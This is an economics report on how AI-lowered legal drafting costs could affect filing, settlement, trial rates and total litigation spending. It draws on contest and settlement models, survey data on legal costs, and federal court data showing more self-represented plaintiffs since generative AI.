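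O'Keefe (2025) asks in a title, *Will AI Lawyers Make Swords or Shields?* In the basic contest, a page that helps A attack is worth exactly as much as a page that helps B defend. In practice, the answer depends on which side was short of help and on whether the cost of writing claims falls faster than the cost of answering them. Debt collectors could already file claims cheaply before generative AI, so better drafting may help them little, while a defendant who would otherwise not have responded has much more to gain.

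## Filing and settling when lawsuits are cheap

The models so far assume that both sides are already in court. To get there, a plaintiff has to decide to sue and the two sides have to fail to settle. Cheaper legal work affects both steps, and it can increase the number of trials and total spending even when each trial costs less.

### The decision to sue

Under the basic condition in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981), a plaintiff sues if the award multiplied by the chance of winning is at least the cost of going to trial, assuming each side pays its own costs. With $10,000 at stake, a plaintiff facing legal costs of $1,000 needs at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if costs fall to $10.

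Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, suggests that starting a lawsuit costs roughly $5,000, based on 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour.

Plaintiffs may sue more or less often than is best for society, because they ignore both the costs they impose on defendants and courts and the effect of lawsuits on how careful other people are. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm could spend $10 to cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Suing would cost the victim $3,000, so nobody sues, the firm takes no care, and accidents cost $100 on average. Now suppose, in an extension calculated for this report, that suing costs $300 and defending costs $200. Victims will sue, the firm will spend the $10, and the average total cost, including precautions and lawsuits, will fall to $25. If no precaution would help, the same fall in legal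 costs only adds lawsuits that move money from one party to another.

Plaintiffs may also sue because they expect to settle. Shavell (2026) points out that plaintiffs settle only when they expect to do better than at trial, so the possibility of settling makes suing more attractive.

### The decision to settle

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out in the early 1970s when a dispute will end in a trial. Suppose firm A is suing firm B for V. Let q1 be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, q2 be B's estimate of A's chance, and e1 and e2 be what A and B would spend on a trial. A will accept no less than q1·V − e1, and B will pay up to q2·V + e2. There is an amount that suits both if

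(q1 − q2)V ≤ e1 + e2.

The left side is the parties' disagreement about the expected award, and the right side is what they would save by settling. A plaintiff's confidence alone does not cause a trial, because a defendant who agrees that the plaintiff's case is strong will offer more to settle. Shavell (2003) says the plaintiff has to be more confident than the defendant thinks is justified.

Suppose V is $100,000, A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and B thinks A's chance is 45 per cent. Their estimates of the claim's expected value differ by $15,000.

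| Trial costs, each side | Least A will accept | Most B will pay | Result | Spent on trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $35,000 | $70,000 | settlement | nothing |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | settlement | nothing |
| $5,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 | trial | $10,000 |
| $250 | $59,750 | $45,250 | trial | $500 |

The two sides spend nothing on trial while a trial would cost each of them more than $7,500. Their combined spending jumps to almost $15,000 when the cost drops just below that level, then shrinks as the cost falls further. A moderate cut in trial costs can therefore lead to more spending than no cut at all.

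In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz expects more trials if AI makes lawyers much more productive. In his simulation, each side has an imprecise estimate of how strong the case is, and they go to trial if their estimates are too far apart. Halving the cost of litigation multiplied the number of trials by 2.3 in the main version, which implies that total spending would rise by about 15 per cent. In other versions the multiple ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, so spending could fall by half or rise by 70 per cent. Abramowicz did not fit the simulation to real cases and doubts that anyone could easily do so.

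Some evidence suggests that cheaper litigation leads to more lawsuits and a smaller share of settlements. Abramowicz cites Chang and Klerman's comparison of large economies, in which countries with higher litigation costs had fewer lawsuits and settled a larger share of them. But these countries also differ in many other ways.

AI can also change the terms of a settlement. Curl and colleagues call it a core premise of litigation economics that the side with higher costs settles on worse terms. Gans (2024), *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, assumes that the two sides split the gain from settling equally. On that assumption, A and B would settle for $52,500 if a trial cost them $25,000 each. If AI cut only B's costs, to $5,000, they would settle for $42,500, so A would receive $10,000 less even if neither side filed anything.

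### If trials cost as much as before

The table assumes that a trial becomes cheaper when legal work does. Under the constant-spending result, trials cost the same because both sides use the saving to do more work, so the reason to settle remains.

For example, suppose that in the earlier contest model, where the facts multiply each side's effort, A puts the weight of the facts in its favour at 0.6, B puts that weight at 0.45, and each knows the other's estimate. With r = 1, each would spend between $24,000 and $25,000 on a trial, whether a page cost $500 or $5. Settling would save them about $48,800 together, far more than their $15,000 disagreement, so they settle at either price.

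Trials still happen in this model, but only when both sides are very confident. If A and B are equally optimistic, they go to trial when each would put its own chance of winning above 71 per cent. If a trial cost a fixed $5,000 each, 55 per cent would be enough. (These are original calculations.)

Legal bills are the most direct evidence of which model is more accurate. If spending per trial falls along with the price of drafting, the table is a good guide and more disputes should reach trial. If spending stays level while filings get longer, the contest model fits better and the settlement rate should change little. Data on the gap between the plaintiff's final demand and the defendant's final offer before trial would also help, because the gap should shrink if trials become cheaper and parties go to court over smaller differences.

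The overall settlement rate would be a poor test of whether AI changes how people handle a given type of claim. If AI leads people to file many small claims they would not have filed before, the rate could change even if they handled existing types of claims the same way. Researchers would need to compare claims of the same kind and size. Courts with strict page limits could serve as a comparison group, since litigants there can't spend the whole saving on longer filings. Those litigants' legal bills should fall more than bills elsewhere, and more of their cases should go to trial.

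### Suits brought for their nuisance value

Some plaintiffs sue with no intention of going to trial. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain how they can profit even when the defendant knows they don't plan to go to trial.

In their example, a plaintiff has a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs $25, and a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for an expected award of $10, so the plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant fought it. But fighting it would cost the defendant $200, and ignoring it would mean losing $1,000 by default. If the plaintiff demands $180, the defendant's cheapest choice is to pay.

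The most that such a plaintiff can extract is the cost of the defence, or the amount claimed if that is smaller. The profit is the gap between this and the cost of filing. Suppose a plaintiff today pays a $400 court fee and $1,600 for drafting, while the defendant would have to spend $5,000 on an answer. The gap is $3,000. If AI cuts the plaintiff's drafting cost to a tenth, filing costs $560 and the gap grows to $4,440. If it also cuts the defendant's cost to a tenth, the answer costs $500, less than filing, and the suit no longer pays. The court fee is what makes the difference here, since AI doesn't reduce it. (The figures are illustrative.)

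Defending a lawsuit may not become cheap as quickly as filing one. Rosenberg and Shavell note that defendants have one fairly inexpensive response, a motion to dismiss, but that a skilled plaintiff can write a complaint that survives it. The defendant must then gather evidence, which is usually expensive. AI could help unskilled plaintiffs write such complaints, while defendants would still have to find documents and interview staff. Law firms are already advising companies on containing this cost. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* recommends assessing every claim from a plaintiff without a lawyer early and consistently.

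The same tactic can help people with good claims. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, a plaintiff has a 70 per cent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. The expected award is $210, so the plaintiff would not go to trial, but can still settle for up to $200 because defending the suit would cost the defendant that much.

If litigation became a hundred times cheaper for both sides and the $25 cost of filing stayed the same, this plaintiff could credibly threaten a trial. The defendant would then pay up to $212, which is the expected award plus $2 for the defence. The plaintiff with the 1 per cent chance could also threaten a trial, but would get at most $12 and so would not file. When litigation is cheap for both sides, settlements depend mostly on the merits. (This is an original calculation from Rosenberg and Shavell's formulas.)

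In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, making the loser pay stops nuisance suits entirely, because a defendant who fights recovers the cost of the defence. In practice it would only reduce them. If winners recover three quarters of their costs, as in England, a defendant facing a $5,000 defence would still pay up to $1,250 to settle. Rosenberg and Shavell also caution that a loser-pays rule encourages plaintiffs who are likely to win to sue, so it might not reduce the total number of lawsuits.

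### Bluffs and credible threats

Defendants can often respond cheaply at first, so a nuisance suit of this kind would extract little. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) gives a different explanation, in which the defendant doesn't know whether the plaintiff is bluffing. An offer is wasted on a bluffer, who would have dropped the case anyway, but it may avoid a costly trial against a serious plaintiff.

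Suppose the value of a trial to serious plaintiffs ranges evenly from zero to $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides $50,000 in total. With no bluffers, Bebchuk's equations imply that the defendant should offer $50,000, and half of the plaintiffs will accept. If a fifth of plaintiffs are bluffing, the best offer is $25,000, and three quarters of the serious plaintiffs reject it and go to trial. Once a third are bluffing, the defendant offers nothing. If total trial costs were only $10,000, one bluffer in 11 plaintiffs would be enough to end offers. (The numbers are original.)

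Cheap filing hurts serious plaintiffs if it attracts bluffers. Lower trial costs make bluffing less profitable, and they also turn some bluffers into serious plaintiffs by making their cases worth pursuing.

A plaintiff can also make a threat to sue credible by spreading out the costs, as Bebchuk argued in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996). Suppose the expected award is $10,000 and litigation would cost each side $12,000. If the plaintiff had to pay all of it at once, the threat would be empty. But if the plaintiff pays in two stages of $6,000, then after the first stage it can spend another $6,000 to win an expected $10,000. The defendant would then settle for about $10,000, so the plaintiff is willing to pay for the first stage too. Knowing this, the defendant settles at the start.

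Other economists doubt that this works so generally. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, show that it depends on how the parties bargain and fails if they take turns making offers. Klement finds that it also works less well when the defendant has private information about its liability, since the defendant may refuse to settle in order to signal a strong case.

Costs that the plaintiff has already paid have a similar effect. In Rasmusen's example, another case costs a company almost nothing because its lawyer is on a fixed salary and has nothing else to do. A flat monthly AI subscription would do the same for an individual. Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, add that a plaintiff may sue hoping that information found during the case will make it worth continuing. Such suits become more attractive if AI makes the early stages cheap.

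### Filing many claims

A business that brings thousands of similar claims can write one complaint and adapt it. It can also afford to lose money on a few trials to show that it is willing to go to trial. To give an original example, suppose each claim has an expected award of $1,000 and would cost the plaintiff $3,000 to try. A claimant with only one claim would not go to trial. A business with 500 claims could try ten of them, at an expected total loss of $20,000. If this convinced the defendant that the business would try the rest, the defendant would pay up to $1,000 more on each of the other 490. AI would make this reputation cheaper to build by lowering the cost of trials. The business would no longer need the reputation once a trial cost less than $1,000, because each claim would then be worth trying.

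Defendants gain from repetition too. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a defendant facing 1,000 nuisance suits that raise the same issues. Preparing the common facts costs $20,000 and each case needs another $50 of work, so the average defence costs $70. No plaintiff can then extract more than $70, and none will sue if filing costs more than that. A defendant can also fight early claims at a loss to discourage later ones. The advantage may therefore depend on how similar the claims are. If AI lets a firm tailor each complaint to a different customer's records, the defendant will be able to reuse less work from one case to the next.

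### Forecasts that both sides believe

Cheaper trials make settlement harder in the standard model, but AI could also make it easier by reducing disagreement about the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are disputing $100,000, face trial costs of $5,000 each, and both accept an AI forecast that A has a 52 per cent chance of winning. A will accept at least $47,000 and B will pay up to $57,000, so they settle, even though the outcome of a trial is as uncertain as before.

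A forecast of the trial's outcome can lead to a settlement even if only one side buys it. In Gans's model, the forecast is perfectly accurate, and the buyer reveals it only if it is favourable. The other side knows that the buyer has it, so it can infer from silence that the forecast is bad for the buyer. Gans also finds that parties who already agree about the odds will settle without buying a forecast, to save its price. If they disagree enough to go to trial and have equal trial costs, each would pay up to its own trial costs for a forecast. Cheap trials therefore reduce what litigants will pay for forecasts that might prevent them, though this matters little if forecasts are also cheap.

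The best evidence comes from Mexico City's labour court, which handles about 25,000 cases a year, mostly workers suing over unfair dismissal. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, used past case files to predict the outcomes of ongoing cases and gave these predictions to the parties. They found that this nearly doubled the settlement rate. But it worked only when the worker was present to receive the prediction, which suggests that workers' lawyers did not always pass it on or act on it. Giving workers information before they contacted a lawyer also led to more settlements before any lawsuit.

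The forecasts do not have to be very accurate to encourage settlement. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a statistical model could predict a few cases with near certainty, but a large middle group remained uncertain. Given one random case that the plaintiff won and another that ended differently, the model gave the first a higher chance of a plaintiff win 81 per cent of the time. Two parties who accepted an even-odds forecast from such a model would still have good reason to settle.

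Getting both parties to accept the same forecast is difficult. If A and B each describe the dispute to their own AI system, each forecast will reflect one side's account of the facts, and both parties may become more confident. Forecasts seem most likely to help when the parties agree on what happened but disagree about how a court will apply the law, or when a neutral body supplies the forecast, as in Mexico City.

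## Legal spending before generative AI

For a hundredfold fall in the price of a page, the models described so far predict changes in total spending ranging from a fivefold rise to a 98 per cent fall. Nobody could observe such a fall in price before generative AI. But lawyers have long handled disputes whose stakes differ a hundredfold, and in the models, raising the stakes a hundredfold has much the same effect as cutting the price a hundredfold.

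### Stakes as a stand-in for price

Firm A chooses the number of pages that makes p1·V − c·x1 as large as possible. Dividing by c does not change the best choice, and it leaves

p1·(V/c) − x1.

If firm B has the same stake and costs, the number of pages each files therefore depends only on V/c. In the dispute over $100,000, V/c is 200 when a page costs $500 and 20,000 when it costs $5. It is also 20,000 in a $10 million dispute at $500 a page. So the pages that firms already file in $10 million disputes show how many they would file over $100,000 if pages became a hundred times cheaper. (This argument is original.)

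If firms spend 100 times as much on the larger dispute, each files 5,000 pages in it. At $5 a page, those pages cost $25,000, which is the constant-spending result. If firms spend less than 100 times as much, cheaper pages will lower total spending. In general, if spending rises by e per cent when the stakes rise by 1 per cent, spending falls by 1 − e per cent when the price of effort falls by 1 per cent. Economists call e an elasticity, and in the standard contest it equals 1.

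The argument assumes that pages affect a judge in the same way in large and small disputes. It also applies only to the part of the bill that becomes cheaper, not to court fees or the hours witnesses spend being questioned.

### What federal cases cost

The best data come from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. In 2009 it surveyed lawyers about civil cases that had ended in the last quarter of 2008, and about 47 per cent replied. Lee and Willging (2010), in *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, used answers from 828 plaintiffs' lawyers and 715 defendants' lawyers to estimate what makes a case expensive. When the stakes were 1 per cent higher, costs were 0.25 per cent higher for both plaintiffs and defendants. At that rate, a case with ten times as much at stake would cost only about 1.8 times as much.

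Taken at face value, an elasticity of 0.25 contradicts the constant-spending result. If pages became a hundred times cheaper, each firm in the $100,000 dispute would file about 158 pages instead of 50, and its bill would fall from $25,000 to about $800.

The true elasticity is probably higher than 0.25. Lee and Willging compared cases that were alike in length, number of witnesses questioned, size of law firm and whether there was a trial. A client with more at stake would hire a larger firm and question more witnesses, so their estimate leaves out much of the response to higher stakes. Lee and Willging describe costs at firms with more than 500 lawyers as more than double those of lawyers working alone, but an exact conversion of their coefficients gives about three times for plaintiffs and almost five times for defendants. The lawyers also had to estimate the stakes after the case was over,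 and errors in those estimates would make the link between stakes and costs look weaker than it was.

The spread of the raw figures gives a rough ceiling. In Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, the 10th percentile for plaintiffs was $1,600 in costs and $14,590 in stakes, and the 95th was $280,000 in costs and almost $4 million in stakes. If the cases with the highest stakes had always been the most expensive, the elasticity would be about 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for defendants. Even at these ceilings, a hundredfold fall in price would cut plaintiffs' spending by about 30 per cent and defendants' by about three quarters. (These are original calculations.)

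Spending is also lower than in the standard contest. Lee and Willging measured the stakes, V in the model, as the gap between the best and worst outcomes a client could reasonably expect. The median stake was $160,000 for plaintiffs and $200,000 for defendants. If decisiveness, r, is 1, each side should spend a quarter of its stake, which is $40,000 for the plaintiff and $50,000 for the defendant. The median costs were $15,000 and $20,000. Those amounts would fit an r of about 0.4, but many of the cases settled, so the bills cover only part of a contest.

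Besides the money at stake, some litigants worry about their reputation or about similar claims that may follow. Lee and Willging found that costs were about 42 per cent higher for plaintiffs and 25 per cent higher for defendants where such concerns were dominant. This fits the model, in which anything that makes winning more valuable raises spending.

The model predicts spending less accurately under contingency fees, where the plaintiff's lawyer pays the costs and takes a share of any award, typically a third. Such a lawyer should spend like a litigant with a third of the stake. In the $100,000 dispute with r = 1, the lawyer would spend $6,250, a quarter of what a client paying by the hour would spend (an original calculation). In the survey, plaintiffs' lawyers who billed by the hour reported costs only about 25 per cent higher than the others, most of whom worked for contingency fees.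 Professional habits and the minimum work that any case requires may limit how far lawyers adjust their spending to their incentives.

There is no comparable survey from just before generative AI. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions but drew only 91 replies, too few for meaningful conclusions.

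### Patent cases

Patent lawyers' estimates suggest that legal spending responds more strongly to the amount at stake. The American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) gives their estimates of what a patent infringement case costs through trial and appeal. Curl and colleagues interpret similar figures from a 2017 survey as the cost to one side.

| Amount at risk | 2014 | 2022 | 2024 |
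|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | $600,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $3,100,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $25 million or more | $5,000,000 | $3,625,000 | $3,500,000 |

The amount at risk is about five times as high in the third row as in the second, if a typical case lies at the geometric midpoint of each range. In the six surveys from 2014 to 2024, the median cost was 1.55 to 3 times as high in the third row as in the second. This implies that the elasticity of cost with respect to the amount at risk is between 0.3 and 0.7 (an original calculation). Unlike the regression, this comparison does not hold the amount of legal work constant, so it should come closer to the full response of spending to the amount at risk.

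The surveys are a poor guide to changes over time. The median for cases worth $1 million to $10 million halved between 2014 and 2016, when AIPLA also began reporting the cost of the first stage separately. Only 34 lawyers answered the question about average patent costs in the latest survey, so the fall between 2022 and 2024 is weak evidence that AI had any effect.

In 2022, the two sides in a patent case worth less than $1 million would together have spent $1.2 million, so rent dissipation was more than 100 per cent. Where at least $25 million was at risk, they would have spent at most 29 per cent of it. This suggests that a patent trial requires a large minimum of work whatever the stakes, which the basic contest model leaves out. A company might still fight a small case because it expects to use the patent against others, but most owners would settle or not sue. If AI makes the minimum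 work cheaper, each trial will cost less, but more small disputes will be worth taking to trial.

### When both sides hire a lawyer

The elasticities describe how much litigants spend, but not whether their efforts cancel out. The best evidence on that comes from wage disputes in New Jersey. From 1978 to 1995, when a town could not agree on pay with its police officers or firefighters, each side proposed a raise and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, compares the results of 814 of these cases according to who had hired a lawyer.

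The employer won 41 per cent of the time when neither side had a lawyer, 71 per cent when only the employer had one, and 19 per cent when only the union had one. When both had lawyers, the employer won 45 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with no lawyers.

Ashenfelter and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by hiring a lawyer whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. This is true only if a lawyer is worth the fee. Fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. A permanent 1 per cent raise for one police officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000, and a lawyer moved the arbitrator's preferred raise by more than two percentage points. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer was worth hiring in a dispute covering as few as five to ten employees.

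These results also provide a test of the ratio formula. If a lawyer multiplies a side's effective effort, hiring one should multiply that side's odds of winning by the same factor whether or not the opponent has a lawyer. In New Jersey, having a lawyer multiplied the employer's odds by 3.5 and the union's by 3.0. Applied to the result with no lawyers, these two factors predict that the employer will win 45 per cent of the time when both sides have lawyers, which is exactly the share it won. The table applies the same calculation, which is original to this report, to three other sets of disputes that Ashenfelter and colleagues describe.

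| Dispute and measure of success | No lawyers | Only this side | Only the opponent | Both | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey wages, employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% | 45% |
| Dismissed workers, union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| California custody, mother wins | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% | 66% |
| Pittsburgh civil claims, share awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% | 49% |

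The formula comes within about a percentage point in three of the four. Some of this closeness must be luck, because only 61 of the New Jersey cases had no lawyers, which gives the figure of 41 per cent a margin of error of about 12 points. The test also compares having a lawyer with not having one, so it can't show whether the hundredth hour of a lawyer's work still affects the outcome as much as the formula implies, which the constant-spending result requires.

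Selection is also a problem, because lawyers may turn down weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in wage disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to propose a more reasonable figure. When they controlled for the proposals and the year in the 620 cases with enough information, a lawyer still changed either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. The problem is worse in custody cases, because nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted it most.

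In Pittsburgh, whether a plaintiff gained from hiring a lawyer depended on the fee and on whether the defendant had a lawyer. Against a defendant without one, a plaintiff who hired a lawyer received 82 per cent of the claim instead of 60, but a fee of a third of the award reduced that to 55 per cent. Against a defendant with a lawyer, hiring one left the plaintiff with 43 per cent after the fee, instead of 24. A free substitute of the same quality would be worth using in both situations. Cheap AI help could therefore start an arms race in disputes where neither side now finds a lawyer worth the money.

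The New Jersey arms race took years to develop. Both sides had lawyers in 30 per cent of cases in 1978, and in 67 per cent of those between 1990 and 1995. By the end, each side was hiring a lawyer about 90 per cent of the time. Employers started hiring lawyers later than unions did, and hired them more often once they had been through arbitration. The effects of AI could likewise be misjudged from its first few years, when one side may have adopted it and the other may not yet have responded.

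Lawyers did some good at first. Between 1978 and 1983, the two sides' proposals were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests lawyers were correcting their clients' unrealistic expectations. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no such effect in later years. They also note that some unions and employers have escaped the dilemma by agreeing to a fast form of arbitration that usually bans lawyers. Such an agreement is easier to reach for parties who expect to meet again than for strangers in a lawsuit.

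### How much of the money goes to lawyers

Studies of medical malpractice come closer to measuring rent dissipation. *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (Studdert, Mello, Gawande and colleagues, 2006) uses doctors' reviews of a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. For every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to administrative expenses, including lawyers, experts and courts.

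According to a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, the 54-cent figure is the sum of the insurers' defence costs and a standard contingency fee of 35 per cent of the compensation. For each dollar of compensation, the insurer paid $1.19, including 19 cents for its own defence. The patient kept 65 cents after paying the 35-cent fee.

The 54 per cent from Studdert and colleagues is a share of the amount paid, while the 50 per cent dissipation in the contract dispute between A and B is a share of the amount in dispute. If claimants receive half of the amount in dispute on average, costs divided by payments equal r in the contest model. This would put r at about 0.54, again well below 1 (an original calculation).

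However, most of the measured cost is a fixed percentage, which makes it a poor measure of effort. A lawyer who takes 35 per cent of a $100,000 settlement receives $35,000 whether the case took 20 hours or 200. If AI cut the hours, the ratio of costs to compensation would hardly change unless competition forced lawyers to accept a smaller percentage. The lawyer, not the patient, would benefit from the time saved. Studies of contingency-fee cases should therefore record hours as well as payments.

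Little of the money was spent fighting baseless claims. The reviewers found many claims with no evidence of medical error, but most received no compensation, and all such claims together accounted for only 13 to 16 per cent of the system's total costs. Claims that involved errors accounted for 78 per cent of the administrative costs. Better screening of weak claims would therefore have saved relatively little. The larger expense was disputes over how much injured patients should receive, in which both sides have reason to keep adding effort.

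### Digital documents

Digitisation is the closest precedent for a sudden fall in the price of legal work. Lawyers could search electronic files much faster than boxes of paper, but they also had far more to search. Curl and colleagues conclude that the change did not make litigation cheap, though they accept that the evidence is too limited to establish what digitisation caused.

The 2009 survey repeated questions from a 1997 study, so comparing them shows how costs changed as many documents became electronic. After inflation, the median cost to plaintiffs rose by 12 per cent and the median cost to defendants did not change. The median share of costs spent on discovery fell from 50 per cent to 20 per cent for plaintiffs and to 27 per cent for defendants. Discovery may therefore have become much cheaper while lawyers spent the savings on other work, as the constant-spending result predicts.

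Other figures in Lee and Willging make this interpretation less certain. The median cost of discovery fell from 3 to 1.6 per cent of the stakes for plaintiffs but rose from 3 to 3.3 per cent for defendants. Plaintiffs more often requested electronic documents and defendants more often had to produce them, so plaintiffs may have received most of the benefit. Lee and Willging also caution that two surveys 12 years apart can't establish a trend.

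The median cost to defendants was $40,000 in cases with electronic discovery and $15,000 in cases without it, but the cases with electronic discovery also tended to be larger and more complex. Once Lee and Willging controlled for these differences, defendants who produced electronic documents but did not request them did not have significantly higher costs. Defendants who did both paid about 17 per cent more, and plaintiffs who did both paid about 48 per cent more.

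The cost of electronic discovery was also concentrated in a small number of cases. Where a party had requested electronic documents, those documents accounted for a median of 5 per cent of plaintiffs' discovery costs and 10 per cent of defendants'. In the top 5 per cent of these cases, the share was above 70 per cent for both.

This may explain why big companies gave a bleaker account. According to Curl and colleagues, Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. These company totals could have risen because companies faced more large cases, even if each case cost the same. Business groups were also campaigning for new rules at the time. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), submitted jointly with two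 other groups to the federal courts' rules committee, blamed high litigation costs on discovery in particular.

Discovery costs can also push an opponent into settling, as in the earlier model where each side's pages impose costs on the other. In the 2009 survey, 27 per cent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 30 per cent of defendants' lawyers said the cost of discovery had made settlement more likely. Only 2 to 3 per cent said the case would not have settled without that cost. This pressure seems to have affected settlement in a minority of ordinary federal cases.

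Court rules can keep spending constant. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. Curl and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholars David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach that judges may allow broader requests as each document becomes cheaper to produce. Suppose a judge considers $5,000 of document review reasonable in a $100,000 dispute. That covers 1,000 documents at $5 each, or 100,000 at 5 cents each. The cost stays at $5,000 even if neither party wants an arms race.

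### Debt collection in bulk

In debt collection, plaintiffs file lawsuits in bulk and defendants seldom answer them. Curl and colleagues report that debt collection lawsuits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. In Texas, debt claims more than doubled between 2014 and 2018 and reached 30 per cent of the state's civil caseload. In Michigan, they made up 37 per cent of filings in the civil district courts by 2019.

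These figures show that courts received millions of standardised claims a year well before language models could write them. Cheaper paperwork may have contributed to the growth, but people may also have owed more, or creditors may have become quicker to sue.

More than 70 per cent of defendants in these cases lose by default, so most of the cases are hardly contests. Tullock's formula describes a default judgment accurately, because under it a party who files one page is certain to beat a party who files nothing. Spending on each case is low, and the main cost falls on people who lose money they did not owe.

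The default rate also helps to determine how many lawsuits are worth filing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a collector sues for $2,000, can collect any judgment it wins, and drops every case in which the defendant responds. If 70 per cent of defendants default, the average lawsuit brings in $1,400, so the collector can profit even from claims it could never prove, provided filing costs less than that. If only 10 per cent defaulted, the average would be $200. Helping defendants respond would therefore protect them and could also discourage collectors from filing weak claims against others. Cutting the collector's filing cost from $200 to $20 would have a smaller effect, raising its average profit at a 70 per cent default rate from $1,200 to $1,380.

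## Courts and complaint handlers since generative AI

People without lawyers have filed far more lawsuits in the US federal courts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The entry model predicts this if AI makes a first acceptable complaint easier to write. Court records also show how much activity each case involves and how it ends, but not what the parties spent.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

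Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, searched the records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since October 2004 and counted the pro se cases, in which a person goes to court without a lawyer. They left out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, such as claims over a product recall. They also ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year since 2019 through software that detects AI-written text.

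| Year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before ChatGPT | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | | 18.0% |

The case counts are for fiscal years, which begin in October. The number of pro se cases in 2023 was already 18 per cent above the earlier average, but hardly any of the sampled complaints contained AI text and the pro se share of all cases had not risen. AI more plausibly explains the growth in 2024 and 2025.

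It is unclear whether growth has continued at the same pace. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 "as of May" but does not specify when that year began. The annual rate is about 44,000, only slightly above 2025, if the count covers October to May, but about 70,000 if it covers January to May.

Plaintiffs account for almost all of the increase. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Only plaintiffs choose whether to start a lawsuit, so easier filing should produce this pattern.

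The increase also came mostly in formulaic types of case. Shah and Levy divided 86 case types into two groups by how often people represented themselves before 2022. The pro se share rose sharply in the group where this was common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in the other, which includes patents and product liability. The courts publish standard complaint forms for types that make up 63 per cent of cases in the first group, and for no type in the second. Pro se filings in 2025 exceeded their highest annual total before ChatGPT in all but six states, so a change in one court's policy can't explain the increase.

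*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found much the same in about 2.8 million filings. Pro se plaintiffs brought 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT and 16.94 per cent afterwards, and their share reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Annual growth in the share rose from less than 0.1 percentage points to three, which is consistent with people adopting the technology gradually.

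Some of these plaintiffs might otherwise have hired a lawyer. In Cohen-Sasson's data, pro se filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell by 3.2 per cent, from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if the entire fall came from people who filed pro se instead, they would account for only about 45 per cent of the increase in pro se filings (an original calculation). Lawyer-filed cases might have grown without AI, in which case more people switched than the fall indicates. But Shah and Levy's totals imply that represented cases in 2025 were about 7 per cent above their average before ChatGPT, so there is little sign that lawyers lost many clients this way.

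Most of the new plaintiffs filed without a fee waiver. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, but courts waive the fee for people who can't afford it. According to Cohen-Sasson, the share of pro se filings with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Filings with a waiver rose by about 31 per cent and filings without one by about 72 per cent (original calculation). For most of the newcomers, the obstacle was probably the work of writing a complaint or the price of a lawyer, not the court fee.

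### More work in each case

Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, in the 54 of 94 federal districts where they could measure this. Docket entries record everything that happens in a case, including motions, responses, orders and hearings.

Pro se entries per court rose to 2.58 times their earlier level because there were more cases and each one involved more work. The average number of entries per pro se case rose 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Each court must therefore have had about 87 per cent more pro se cases, since 1.38 times 1.87 is 2.58. In proportional terms, about two thirds of the growth in entries came from more cases and one third from more work per case (an original calculation).

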